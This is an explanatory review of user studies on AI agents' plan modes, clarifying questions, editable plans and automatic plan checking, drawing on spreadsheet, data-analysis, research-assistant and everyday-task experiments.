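OpenAI started to roll out GPT-6 for ordinary chat on 7 October 2026. The model can begin its answer while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. This doesn't apply at the highest effort setting, Pro, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. The user can start reading sooner, but the text is the first part of the answer, not a plan for it, so omissions are as hard to notice as in any streamed answer. OpenAI doesn't mention an upfront plan on the help page or in its release note for GPT-6, so it is unclear whether ordinary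 ChatGPT answers still begin with one.

### Plan modes and separate agents

In June 2026, Kumar and colleagues compared the plan modes of four coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Cline and the agent mode of the code editor VS Code. In all four, the user decided when to switch between planning and acting, and the agent could read the user's code during planning but not change it. All four also asked clarifying questions before planning and marked their progress through the steps while carrying out the plan.

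VS Code and Cursor kept the plan visible as a lasting document, while Claude Code and Cline did not. None of the four let users edit the steps in place or run only part of the plan, but such tools change often, so these findings may be out of date.

When a user asks for a change in the chat instead of editing the plan directly, the agent writes a new version of the plan. It may include her change but also alter a step she was happy with, so she has to read the whole plan again. With direct editing, the other steps stay as they were and the changed step contains exactly the words she typed. The Excel prototype that Kumar and colleagues built allows direct editing, and Microsoft has since released a plan mode in Excel based on their work.

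#### Dividing planning from acting

Kumar and colleagues first gave one agent the instructions for both planning and execution. It sometimes used the wrong tools, for example by trying to edit the spreadsheet during planning or the plan during execution. They solved this by dividing the work between two agents, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The planning agent, which asks the questions and writes the plan, can read the workbook but has no tools for changing it. When the user presses "Execute Plan", the acting agent takes over. It can read the plan and has the tools for editing the workbook, but it can change the plan only by marking each step as pending, in progress or done.

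This division gives the user two guarantees that no prompt could, and both hold even if the model completely misunderstands her. Her workbook stays unchanged while she considers the plan, because the planning agent has no tools that can change it. The steps she approved also stay the same, because the acting agent can't edit them.

The steps themselves are not enforced in the same way. The acting agent reads them as part of its context, then works out which cells to fill and which formulas to write. Kumar and colleagues describe no program that compares those changes with the plan, and the acting agent sets the "done" marks itself, so a mark doesn't prove that the spreadsheet matches the step. The two agents also share the conversation history, so the acting agent may read an edited step alongside earlier messages that contradict it.

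A preview's length and level of detail also limit how much it can show about the model's reading of the request. Kumar and colleagues instructed the planning agent to use at most seven one-sentence steps and to leave out low-level details, so that people could read and edit the plan easily. Such a plan can show that the model intends to add a savings summary, but not that the formula for savings will count the same income twice. Similarly, the outline of the parental-leave guide can't show that the model is using last year's policy.

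Designers could make an approved plan more binding by limiting which tools the agent can use at each step. Suppose the officer deletes "email it to all staff" from her agent's plan. The deletion makes an unwanted email less likely, but the agent can still send one unless the software also removes its email tool. Limiting tools works for actions that software can recognise and block, such as sending, paying or deleting. It helps little with the wording of the guide, because tool permissions can't control whether the agent writes a full section on how to apply or a single line.

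## Do users correct misunderstandings earlier when they see a plan?

In the Excel study by Kumar and colleagues, people using plan mode told the agent more of what they wanted before it changed the spreadsheet. But they gave most of that information when answering the agent's questions, and very little in response to the plan itself. The study tested plans for spreadsheet tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen with an outline of a chat answer.

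### How the Excel study worked

Kumar and colleagues, all at Microsoft, ran the sessions in February 2026 and published the results in July. Their 24 participants used spreadsheets regularly, knew at least basic formulas and had tried AI tools before, but almost none had used an agent inside a spreadsheet.

Each participant did one task in plan mode and a similar one in "Act Mode", in which the agent starts editing immediately. Half the participants built a personal budget and a personal schedule from scratch. The other half searched large datasets to choose a film and their next vacation. The right result depended on each person's circumstances and tastes, so the agent couldn't work everything out from a one-line request. Participants had about 15 minutes per task, or 20 if needed, and thought aloud as they worked.

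The researchers then listed every requirement in the 48 conversations. For the budgets and schedules, a requirement was a new type of information, such as a category of expenses or a particular chart. For the datasets, it was a condition for filtering or sorting a column. They sorted the requirements by what had prompted them:

- **Proactive:** the user volunteered it.
- **Clarification:** the user gave it in answer to a question from the agent.
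- **Plan:** the user mentioned it after seeing the plan.
- **Refinement:** the user mentioned it after seeing the agent's edits to the workbook.

Suppose a user asks for a budget and the agent asks whether it should be weekly or monthly. Her answer, "monthly", is a clarification. If she then notices that the plan has no savings target and asks for one, seeing the plan prompted that requirement. If she asks for a pie chart after seeing the budget itself, that is a refinement.

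The researchers also recorded whether each requirement was new, added detail to an earlier one, repeated it or changed it. To check the coding, two of them independently coded 6 of the 48 conversations, discussed their disagreements and coded again. Their agreement was 0.85 on what had prompted a requirement and 0.62 on how it related to earlier ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

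A late requirement isn't always a correction. The user who asks for a pie chart may be fixing a misunderstanding, or she may have thought of the chart only after seeing the finished budget. The study codes both cases the same way, so it measures when people stated their requirements, which is only a rough guide to when they corrected the agent.

### The questions did more than the plan

The table shows what prompted participants' new requirements in each mode.

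| What prompted the requirement | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| User volunteered it | 46% | 64% |
| Question from the agent | 37% | 1% |
| Seeing the plan | 7% | – |
| Seeing edits to the workbook | 10% | 35% |

Participants averaged 6.5 new requirements in plan mode and 6.4 in Act Mode, so the percentages can be converted to rough counts. Requirements that came up only after the agent had edited the workbook fell from about 2.2 per person in Act Mode to 0.7 in plan mode. Questions prompted about 2.4 requirements per person, while the plan prompted fewer than 0.5, or roughly 11 across all 24 participants.

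Participants also volunteered fewer requirements in plan mode, about 3.0 each instead of 4.1. They had just watched a demonstration in which the agent asked questions, so some may have written a shorter request and waited to be asked. If so, the questions partly drew out requirements that people would otherwise have stated at the start.

The pattern is similar when repeated, changed and more detailed requirements are included. In plan mode, 44% of all requirements were answers to questions and 14% followed edits to the workbook. In Act Mode, about 41% followed edits. Questions also led participants to add detail. Participants elaborated on an earlier requirement 2.0 times on average in plan mode and 0.7 times in Act Mode, and 82% of the plan mode elaborations were answers to questions. The agent asked 99 questions, and participants directly answered 88 of them.

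A question is easier to respond to than a plan because it identifies the decision to be made, while a plan leaves the user to find the problem herself. Someone who has never thought about whether her budget should include irregular expenses can answer a question about them in a few words. If she saw a seven-step plan instead, she would have to notice that it doesn't mention them.

However, the 7% probably understates what a plan could do alone, because the agent asked its questions first and had settled many of the obvious points before the plan appeared. A plan shown without questions might have prompted more requirements.

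The count also gives every requirement the same weight. Removing the legal history from the parental-leave guide, for example, could matter more than several answers about formatting. Kumar and colleagues didn't rate how important each requirement was, so we can't tell whether the 11 or so that came from plans were important.

Only 10 of the 24 participants changed the first plan, mostly through the chat. Just 2 edited it in the plan pane, although 14 praised the ability to do so.

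### Time, cost and the finished workbooks

Plan mode took longer overall, although participants spent fewer turns refining the spreadsheet:

| Average per task | Plan mode | Act Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Turns in the conversation | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| Turns spent refining the spreadsheet | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Tokens the model generated (approximate) | 11,000 | 17,000 |

Measured by tokens, plan mode was about a third cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues attribute the saving to less refinement, but the agent also built less in plan mode. The median budget had 4.5 tables in plan mode and 10.5 in act mode, though the number of distinct features differed much less (9 and 10.5). For the dataset tasks, participants used a median of 4.5 columns in plan mode and 5 in act mode to choose their film or vacation.

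Kumar and colleagues suggest that planning helped participants build spreadsheets closer to their goals. Their questionnaire gives little support for this, since 22 participants were very satisfied with their spreadsheet in Plan Mode and 23 in Act Mode. Participants may have refined less in Plan Mode because the spreadsheet was right sooner, or because they were less willing to keep going after answering questions and reading a plan. Kumar and colleagues also note that the agent may have asked for things users would have mentioned later anyway, or that it would have included without being told. If so, the questions changed when users gave the information but had little effect on the result.

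Participants still preferred plan mode when asked to compare the two directly in the questionnaire. They favoured it for enjoyment, exploring ideas, communicating what they wanted and steering the agent towards their goals, among other things. They also said they paid more attention to the tool in plan mode, perhaps because it had more on the screen. Only those who searched a dataset felt that this took attention away from the task.

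The preference was much stronger among people who built a budget or schedule. Those who searched a dataset were neutral or leaned towards Act Mode on several questions, including which tool they enjoyed more. The 9 participants who already knew what they wanted, giving an above-average number of requirements at the start of both tasks, enjoyed Act Mode more. One participant said plan mode was so much like planning the task unaided that "I might as well just do that myself."

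### What else differed between the modes

Plan mode added both questions and a plan, so the comparison can't show which of them made the difference. To separate the two effects, Kumar and colleagues would also have needed to test a version of the tool with only questions and one with only a plan. Their coding by origin is the only evidence found that compares clarifying questions with plans, but it can't show what either would achieve alone.

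The tutorials differed as well. In the Plan Mode tutorial, the researcher demonstrated the whole process with a gradebook for a maths class, including answers to the agent's questions and the buttons for running the plan. The Act Mode tutorial was mostly a one-sentence example about furniture sales, because the chat interface was already familiar. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may have influenced how participants saw the tools.

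Participants also filled in the questionnaire on the researcher's screen and explained their answers aloud, which may have made them answer more politely. The researchers work for the company that makes Excel, and they acknowledge that this may have biased their interpretation. These problems affect the stated preferences more than the counts of requirements. The fall from 35% to 10% is large, and politeness probably doesn't explain much of it. Still, the study had 24 participants, and the researchers report averages without testing whether chance could explain the differences.

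### When researchers know what the mistakes are

The Excel study can't show how many misunderstandings people missed, because each person wanted something different. An older experiment avoided this problem by using tasks the AI was sure to get wrong. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) gave 18 experienced data analysts six questions to answer from datasets. Each question had two built-in problems. When asked for the highest-rated Nivea products, for example, the AI overlooked Nivea's sub-brands and didn't clean up the column of ratings. The researchers ran every task ten times on each of their three systems, and the AI failed every time.

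The systems differed in what participants could change before the AI wrote its code:

- **Phasewise** first showed its assumptions about the whole task, then a plan, then the code. Users could edit all three.
- **Stepwise** divided the task into smaller steps. For each one, it showed editable assumptions and then the code.
- **Conversational**, the baseline, listed its assumptions but didn't let users edit them. It immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task, and users could respond only with another prompt.

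Participants knew that they were responsible for finding mistakes. When they said they had finished, a researcher checked the result and gave a hint if a problem remained. Across 108 attempts, they needed 31 hints: 13 with Conversational, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise. The difference was not statistically significant, though the order is what one would expect if editable assumptions helped people find mistakes. Average completion times were similar, at about 9 minutes with Conversational, 10 with Stepwise and 11 with Phasewise. Only 7 attempts failed altogether, 4 of them with Stepwise.

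Participants still felt more in control with the editable systems. They also found it easier to intervene when something went wrong and to check the results. But they felt more overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise than in the baseline.

This experiment tests the effect of editing the AI's assumptions more than the effect of seeing them, because the baseline also displayed them. One participant said they accepted the fixed assumptions without much thought but were more critical of the editable ones. If others behaved the same way, being able to edit a preview may encourage people to read it carefully.

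At least one participant clearly corrected a misunderstanding early. In a task about Korean dramas with only one genre, the AI failed to exclude dramas whose genre was listed as "Unknown". The participant, who was using Phasewise, saw this value in a summary of the column shown beside the AI's assumptions and changed the assumptions to deal with it. A plan that said only "keep dramas with one genre" would not have revealed the problem.

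The systems ran on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now several generations old, and current models might avoid some of these mistakes without help. The completion times and the AI's 100% failure rate reflect the models of 2024. The participants' behaviour may be a better guide to the present, since people still have to decide whether to check a plan or wait for a result.

### Waiting for a result before correcting it

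Several of the data analysts chose to wait for the result before correcting the AI. One wanted to see it first and "then trim it". Another expected mistakes in the code even when the plan looked reasonable. Others couldn't tell from the plan how the AI would calculate something, so they ran it to find out. An early chance to correct the AI was of little use to these analysts because the plan didn't contain the information they needed.

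An interface can also discourage users from correcting a plan if doing so discards their later work. In these systems, if a user edited the code and then changed an earlier assumption, the system regenerated everything below that assumption and discarded the edit. Some participants left earlier assumptions alone to avoid losing their work.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that lets users correct an agent's work between steps. The system is a document editor with an agent that helps scientists find and make sense of research papers. The agent suggests several plans, and the user picks one, edits it and decides which steps to do herself. She can run the whole plan or one step at a time. If the agent returns a list of papers, for instance, she can remove the irrelevant ones and add others before it summarises them. She can also rewrite the later steps after seeing the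 earlier results.

In a study carried out in late 2024, 16 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers used Cocoa for one open question from their own projects and a chatbot for another. Both ran on the same agent, built on GPT-4o, with the same tools for searching the scientific literature. Feng and colleagues coded the video recordings to see how people spent each session of about 25 minutes:

| Share of session | Cocoa | Chatbot |
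|---|---|---|
| Planning, or prompting for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Working on the agent's results | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Reading the agent's output | 33.6% | 54.1% |

People using Cocoa spent less of the session reading output and more of it changing output, mostly partway through the task. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in planning time was not. The categories don't match perfectly, because work on the agent's results in Cocoa could also include steps users assigned to themselves.

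Participants completed 86 steps. They edited steps 28 times, added 12 steps, deleted 4, and reassigned steps to themselves or the agent 15 times. This is far more editing than in the Excel study, although scientists working on their own projects may have had more to say about the plan. Feng and colleagues don't report how many of these changes came before the agent had produced anything. Some clearly came afterwards, as when one participant repeated a search to cover their preferred journals and conferences, then updated the rest of the plan.

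Participants rated how easily they could steer each system on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for Cocoa and 3 for the chatbot, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. The two systems did not differ significantly in ease of use (4 and 4.5) or in a combined rating of usefulness (3.5 for both), but with 16 participants, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

Two participants checked and trimmed a list of papers before letting the agent continue. One said that correcting the list later would mean rerunning the steps that followed. Others preferred to run the whole plan first and fix problems afterwards, because the agent could work while they read. For brainstorming, a few people didn't want a full plan, since they couldn't decide on the next step until they had seen the result of the previous one.

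Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week in their own research. In the lab, most had given every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and to save time. Over the week they kept more steps for themselves, often ones that involved strategic decisions or close reading. They also returned to earlier results and revised only the parts of the plan that followed. One participant, for example, kept a set of papers they knew were relevant and changed only what the agent did with them.

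These results suggest that people correct an agent before it finishes when they can inspect its work while it is working. They don't show that the plan itself prompted the corrections, because the chatbot had neither a plan nor editable intermediate results. Feng and colleagues suggest that one way to separate the effects of these two features is to compare Cocoa with a version that has an editable plan but can't run one step at a time.

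### Outlines before ordinary chat answers

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that tests whether people correct misunderstandings earlier when they see an outline before an ordinary chat answer, though one may exist. The closest design is a chat prototype by Min and Xia, which they presented without a user study. In a product announcement, OpenAI claims that correcting GPT-5.4 Thinking's upfront plan midway leads to an answer closer to what the user needs, but that claim can't replace a controlled comparison.

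Two experiments bear on this question indirectly, in different ways. *Papers-to-Posts* (2024) describes a tool for turning research papers into blog posts. The tool lists the paper's contents as bullet points and selects some for the first draft, and the writer can change the selection. In a lab study with 20 people, writers under time pressure were more satisfied with the quality of their posts when they used the tool, mainly because of what the posts covered. But the bullet points describe the source paper, so they show what the model could include but not how it will write the post.

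*Neural Transparency* (2025) describes an online experiment with previews of a chatbot's personality. Participants wrote instructions for an emotional-support companion and predicted how strongly those instructions would bring out each of eight traits. Some saw a visualisation of the expected traits before they started chatting, and everyone could go back and revise their instructions. A user might learn from such a preview that her companion will flatter her, but not what its next answer will contain.

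The spreadsheet results may apply better to long chat answers than to short ones. If an answer takes ten seconds to generate and another ten to skim, a user loses little time by reading it and then asking for a change, as many of the data analysts preferred to do. A long report is closer to the Excel tasks because a late correction means more waiting and rereading. Even for long reports, the Excel study gives designers a reason to first test a simple alternative, a chatbot that asks one or two good questions and shows no outline.

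## Does editing the plan lead to a better result?

Editing fixes some faulty plans but makes some good ones worse. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and six everyday tasks, and the average result hardly changed. Only about half the participants were able to edit the plan, but most of those did, whereas few people did in the Excel study. This experiment therefore shows more clearly how edits affect the work that follows. Like the other evidence on this question, it concerns plans for agent tasks, not outlines of chat answers.

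### Four groups and six tasks

The agent, built on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a numbered plan with sub-steps and then turned each main step into one simulated action, such as buying currency. Participants came from Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and earned an extra 5 pence for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

The experiment had a two-by-two design. Half the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps, and the other half had to use it unchanged. About half of each group then let the agent work alone. The rest checked every action before the agent took it and could give feedback or choose a different action.

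| Number of participants | Agent works alone | User checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Plan stays as written | 63 | 64 |
| User can edit the plan | 61 | 60 |

He and colleagues asked all four groups whether they trusted the plan, which implies that everyone saw it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of editing a plan and can't show whether seeing a plan is better than seeing none.

Three of the six plans were sound and three had a flaw. The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5 after any edits. A plan scored 5 if it covered the whole task with all the necessary details, and 2 if it covered the task but broke the rules of the plan format. They counted a result as correct if the agent did what the user had asked, even if it also took harmless extra actions.

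In the table, a range gives the averages of two groups, one that let the agent work alone and one that checked each action.

| Task | Plan quality, not edited | Plan quality, editable | Correct results, not edited | Correct results, editable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10–13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed) | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 42–44% | 36–52% |
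| Alarms (sound) | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Flights (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Trip to Japan (sound) | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6–23% | 3–22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 53–54% | 47–56% |

Editing the plan had a statistically significant effect on whether results were correct in only two tasks. It improved results on the currency exchange task and worsened them on the alarm task. Overall, it also lowered plan quality by a small but statistically significant amount.

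### Repairing a faulty plan

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan's first main step was to log in, and its second was to "conduct foreign exchange transactions", with both trades listed underneath. The agent could take only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. Someone reading the plan as ordinary English would see nothing wrong with it.

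Nobody who had to use the plan as written got a correct result. Even people who checked each action couldn't go back and add a step for the second trade. Only about one in nine people who could edit the plan got a correct result, although they only had to press "Split step" and the tutorial had explained the rule about one action per step. This fits the small average gain in plan quality, about 0.35, which is what you would get if one person in nine raised the plan from 2 to 5 and everyone else left it at 2.

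Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, so reluctance to edit doesn't explain the low success rate. Across all six tasks, they deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split them 126 times. They had the tool to make the changes the plans needed, but most of their edits were elsewhere.

This flaw came from a quirk of the software, and a current agent would probably make both trades under one heading. The more general difficulty is that a user can't repair a plan without knowing how the agent will interpret each step, and she may not be able to tell that from the plan's text.

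### Spoiling a good one

The alarm task was to set an alarm for 7:30 every weekday morning, then cancel Thursday's and replace it with one at 8:00 in the evening. The agent's original plan did this. When people could edit it, the plan's average quality fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and the share of correct results fell from 89–95% to 75–82%.

He and colleagues don't report which edits were harmful, but parts of the plan could look like mistakes. The first step was headed "Set the alarm for every day", although the detail underneath limited it to Monday to Friday. The plan also set an evening alarm rather than a morning one. Someone who changed either of these may have broken a plan that worked.

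Part of the harm comes from the scoring, because a plan that starts with the top score can't improve. But the credit card and TV repair plans had room to improve, and editing didn't raise their average quality either. The researchers also excluded four participants for producing more than three low-quality plans, so the results may slightly understate the harm.

### A sound plan with a wrong result

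The plan for the trip to Japan was sound and included a step to ask the user which itinerary she wanted, but when the agent carried it out alone, it usually chose an itinerary itself, and one that didn't fit the request. Only 3–6% of these runs ended correctly. When users checked each action, the figure rose to 22–23%, whether or not they had been able to edit the plan. This was the only task where checking actions significantly increased correct results. Even so, more than three-quarters of the people who checked each action let the wrong itinerary through or failed to fix it.

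Across all tasks, the result was correct 1.8% of the time when the plan scored 1 or 2, 59% when it scored 3 or 4, and 66.7% when it scored 5. Fixing a badly broken plan can therefore improve results much more than polishing a decent one. Most of the failures after a perfect plan must have come from the Japan trip, which went wrong far more often than the alarms or the flights.

More recent work suggests that plans rated higher for quality don't reliably lead to better results. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compares several ways of organising an agent's plan. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, the model DeepSeek-V4 got its highest plan-quality score (2.84) with a sequential plan and completed 64% of the tasks. With a plan organised as a search, it scored only 2.53 but completed 91%. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and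 success was at most 0.181, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation in *Plan-Then-Execute* was 0.40, perhaps because its quality scores depended on whether the specific agent used in that study could turn the steps into the right actions. A user may therefore improve a plan's wording or logic without making any difference to the agent.

### More work, and no better judgment

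On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, which measures mental workload, participants who could edit the plan reported higher mental demand, more time pressure and more frustration. Checking each action increased the effort people reported. Those who did both took so much longer that the researchers paid them for forty minutes instead of the planned thirty.

He and colleagues expected editing to make people more critical of the plan, much as debugging makes programmers suspicious of code. People who could edit were less confident in the planning stage, but they were no better at telling good plans from bad ones.

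The researchers measured calibrated trust by giving participants a point for trusting a plan of quality 5 or distrusting any other plan. All four groups averaged 50–51%. Half the original plans were sound, so someone who trusted every one of them without reading would also have scored 50%. On individual tasks, 75–97% of participants judged the sound plans correctly, but only 3–27% judged the flawed ones correctly, so most participants trusted the plan whether it was sound or flawed. On the alarm task, calibrated trust was significantly lower among people who could edit, possibly because some of them trusted a plan they had just made worse.

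A weakness of this measure is that the researchers asked participants whether carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome, but scored their answers against the quality of the plan. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because it lacked a step for looking up the full card number, yet 66–78% of the runs ended correctly. The Japan trip nearly always went wrong, even though its plan was sound and trusting it counted as good judgment. Some participants who scored badly may therefore have predicted the outcome quite well.

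After the agent had finished, He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted the result, and this time compared their answers with the actual outcome. Calibrated trust was between 64% and 66% in all four groups, so neither editing the plan nor checking the actions improved it.

### Better tools for editing

People may edit plans badly because the tools are poor. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility with a prototype called AMBIPOM, which divides a question among specialised agents for code, mathematics, web search and common sense. (The first author here is Zeyu He, while *Plan-Then-Execute* is by Gaole He.) AMBIPOM draws the plan as a graph in which each box is a subtask and each arrow passes a result to the next box. For example, to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books, one subtask might be to look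 up the number of chapters in each book and the next to calculate the average.

The 13 participants, all from one industrial research laboratory, used two versions of the system and answered four questions with each. Every question came with a ready-made plan that could contain errors, and participants had to revise the plan and produce the right answer.

In the basic version, participants could write a comment for an LLM, which then rewrote the whole plan, or change boxes and arrows by hand. The advanced version also let them select part of the plan for the LLM to rewrite, and merge or split boxes, either by hand or automatically.

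| Average | Basic version | Advanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Plan completeness (out of 3) | 2.90 | 2.81 |
| Time per question | 8.2 minutes | 8.3 minutes |
| Mental effort of editing the graph (out of 7) | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The advanced tools made editing feel easier but didn't improve the plans or the answers. With 52 questions answered in each version, the scores work out to 33 correct answers with the advanced tools and 37 without them. This difference is too small to show that the tools did harm, and Zeyu He and colleagues ran no significance tests on these figures. Since people could edit the plan in both versions, the study also can't show whether editing is better than leaving the plan alone.

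Participants weighed effort against risk when they chose a tool. Commenting on the whole plan took little effort, but one participant compared it to "rolling a dice" and worried that the LLM would wreck the parts that already worked. Editing by hand was laborious, and no participant named it as their overall favourite. In the basic version, however, participants rated hand editing 6.4 out of 7 for matching what they intended, and comments 5.6. A high score does not mean the plan was good, because an edit can match the user's intention and still be a mistake.

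People also checked less as the session went on. Early on, many recalculated numbers or inspected the result of each box. Later, when they were tired, they often accepted answers that looked plausible. Zeyu He and colleagues conclude that users find it harder to verify their edits and fit them into the rest of the plan than to make them.

### How a small edit breaks a larger plan

The steps of a plan often depend on one another in ways that a list doesn't always make obvious. The flight plan in *Plan-Then-Execute* has one step to search for an outbound flight and another to book it. A user may delete the search step because it seems too obvious to list, but the booking step needs the flight number that the search supplies. The "Delete step" button in that experiment also removed all of a step's sub-steps, along with any details they contained.

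The clearest evidence for this explanation comes from a separate experiment by Zeyu He and colleagues, in which LLMs made the edits and no people took part. They started with 200 correct plans and damaged them in various ways, for instance by removing a step or combining two steps that should be separate. This produced 1,150 broken plans, each with an instruction describing the repair. An LLM then tried to follow the instruction in one of several ways. For the mathematical problems, the researchers also ran the repaired plans to see whether they produced the right answer:

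| What the LLM did | Adding a missing step | Rewording a step | All repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 86% | 86% | 84% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan in view | 38% | 88% | 66% |
| Rewrote the selected part without seeing the rest | 13% | 90% | 55% |
| Wrote a list of individual edits | 27% | 91% | 55% |

All four methods worked well for rewording a step, which doesn't change its connections to other steps. Adding a step was much harder for the methods that changed only part of the plan, because the new step has to receive the right information and pass on its result. It helped when the LLM could see the whole plan. Letting the LLM change the connections at the edge of the selected part lowered accuracy from 55% to 19% for the version that couldn't see the rest of the plan.

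These figures leave out invalid repairs. Of the 250 attempts to write a list of individual edits, 53 contained an operation the system couldn't carry out. Counting these as failures lowers the method's accuracy from 55% to about 44%.

Rewriting the whole plan had an advantage in this comparison because the instructions for it identified steps by number, while the instructions for a selected part referred to them only as the selection. More importantly, every instruction described the right repair, whereas a real user has to find the fault before describing it.

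Zeyu He and colleagues also tested 51 plans with errors that GPT-3.5 Turbo had made itself, rather than errors added deliberately. Another LLM wrote the feedback. Rewriting the whole plan led to a correct answer for 62% of the mathematical problems but at most a third of the others. Rewriting a selected part hardly ever worked. Most of the original faults were bad connections between steps, and many plans had several faults.

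These scores don't include the effort of rereading a rewritten plan, which users of chat-based plan modes also have to do. When the LLM rewrote the whole plan in the tests, it left at least 97% of the other steps unchanged on average, but a user can't know which ones changed unless the interface marks them.

A document outline is probably less fragile. If the personnel officer deletes "Origins of parental-leave law" from her guide, the section on how to apply still has everything it needs. Some sections do depend on earlier ones, for example for the definition of a term, but the model can usually add the definition where the term is used. No experiment described here tests this.

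### When most plans are already right

Whether editing helps overall depends on how often the plan is wrong. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the chance to edit raised the success rate by about 11.5 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13.5 points on the alarm task. If q is the share of plans that are faulty, and those two tasks were typical, the average change in success would be:

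change = 11.5 × q − 13.5 × (1 − q)

On average, editing would improve results only if q were above 0.54, meaning that more than half of all plans were faulty. But this estimate uses the alarm task, where editing a sound plan did the most harm. Using the flight task's loss of about 3.5 points, which wasn't statistically significant, lowers the threshold to a little under a quarter. These are rough calculations from single tasks, but they show why routine editing is harder to justify when better models make fewer faulty plans.

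Newer models seem to make fewer faulty plans. When Zeyu He and colleagues had three models write 200 plans each, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software couldn't read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced 5. The plans were for well-defined questions with known answers, so the figures don't include plans that are logically sound but don't suit the person who asked.

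Participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* also had a plan-editing tool and a bonus for good plans, which may have encouraged unnecessary changes. Users who change a plan only for a specific reason would probably spoil fewer good ones. The personnel officer who adds "How to apply" is using knowledge the model lacks, which is a better reason to edit than feeling that a step could be tidier.

### Checking an edited plan automatically

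Software could warn users when an edit breaks the plan. Zeyu He and colleagues suggest simple checks for steps that are no longer connected to the rest of the plan, or that need information no other step provides. These checks would catch a deleted flight search. But their results also show that a plan can pass such checks and still be wrong. When the LLM added a missing step without seeing the rest of the plan, all the repaired maths plans passed a test for matching connections, but only 13% gave the right answer.

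Gaole He and colleagues propose showing the agent's expected action beside each step and updating it as the user edits the plan. In the currency task, the user would have seen a purchase of euros beside the second step, but no sale of dollars. Users could then check how the agent interprets the plan as well as how the plan is worded, but the researchers haven't tested the idea.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) goes further, presenting a system that checks whole plans against the user's rules. In one example, a version of the wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle, a family counsellor has to escort three relatives from a waiting room to a counselling room, one at a time. The second relative can't be alone with the first or the third. A correct plan takes the second relative to the counselling room, then the first, and brings the second back to the waiting room before fetching the third.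 If a user deleted the return trip because it looked pointless, two people in conflict would be left alone together.

VeriPlan works in four stages:

1. An LLM, GPT-4 in this version, writes a plan from the user's request. It also extracts the rules that the plan must obey.
2. The user reads each rule in plain English and confirms it or asks for another version. She can also set how strictly the system should enforce it.
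3. LLMs translate the rules and the plan into a formal language. A program called a model checker then examines every state the plan passes through and lists any rules it breaks.
4. The planning LLM uses this list to write a new plan, for up to three attempts. If all of them fail, the user can change the rules and try again.

The rules use linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For example, G (bakingCheesecake → F servingCheesecake) means that at every point in the plan (G), if someone bakes the cheesecake, someone serves it later (F). The model checker applies such a rule the same way every time, unlike an LLM asked whether a plan looks right.

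Users of VeriPlan change the rules and leave the steps to the LLM. This avoids broken connections, because the LLM writes a new plan and the checker tests all of it. The same kind of checker could test a plan the user edited herself, though Lee and colleagues didn't study this.

In a test of the system, 12 people each worked on two of three scenarios: the counsellor's problem, cooking for a dinner party and scheduling a busy week. They tried the full system, a version without the strictness settings, a version in which they couldn't confirm the rules, and an ordinary LLM. They rated the full system's performance significantly higher than the ordinary LLM's, and found it more useful and more satisfying. Ease of use did not differ significantly. One participant learned the trick in the counsellor's problem from the plans themselves: "I never thought you could bring people back to the waiting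 room."

These are ratings of how well the system seemed to work. Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the final plans were correct, so the study doesn't show that automatic checking leads to better results. Participants also solved the same scenario four times, so they may have learned from earlier attempts, although the researchers varied the order of the versions.

Participants rated the system significantly lower on performance, usefulness and satisfaction when it lacked the stage for confirming the rules, even though it still had the model checker. Without this stage, five of the 12 gave up after one or two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it.

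A rule can be mistranslated into a formula even after the user has confirmed it. One of VeriPlan's own examples is the rule that, after the initial planning of a project, the team will allocate resources, review progress and submit the work. Its formula requires all these steps but doesn't require the planning to come first. A model checker would approve a plan with the steps in the wrong order, and a user who reads only the English sentence would have no reason to object. The LLM could also mistranslate the plan, and the user never confirms that translation.

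A checker also can't enforce a rule that nobody has stated. If the personnel officer requires only that the guide be short and describe the company's policy, an outline without "How to apply" will pass.

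## Do users examine a plan or simply accept it?

Many users accept a plan because its steps look sensible, even when the work based on it is wrong. Researchers have tried asking people about a plan's assumptions and listing the assumptions for them, but neither method has clearly reduced the number of errors people accept. The evidence comes from plans for writing tasks and from records of a web-browsing agent's work, and in most cases people could see the result as well as the steps.

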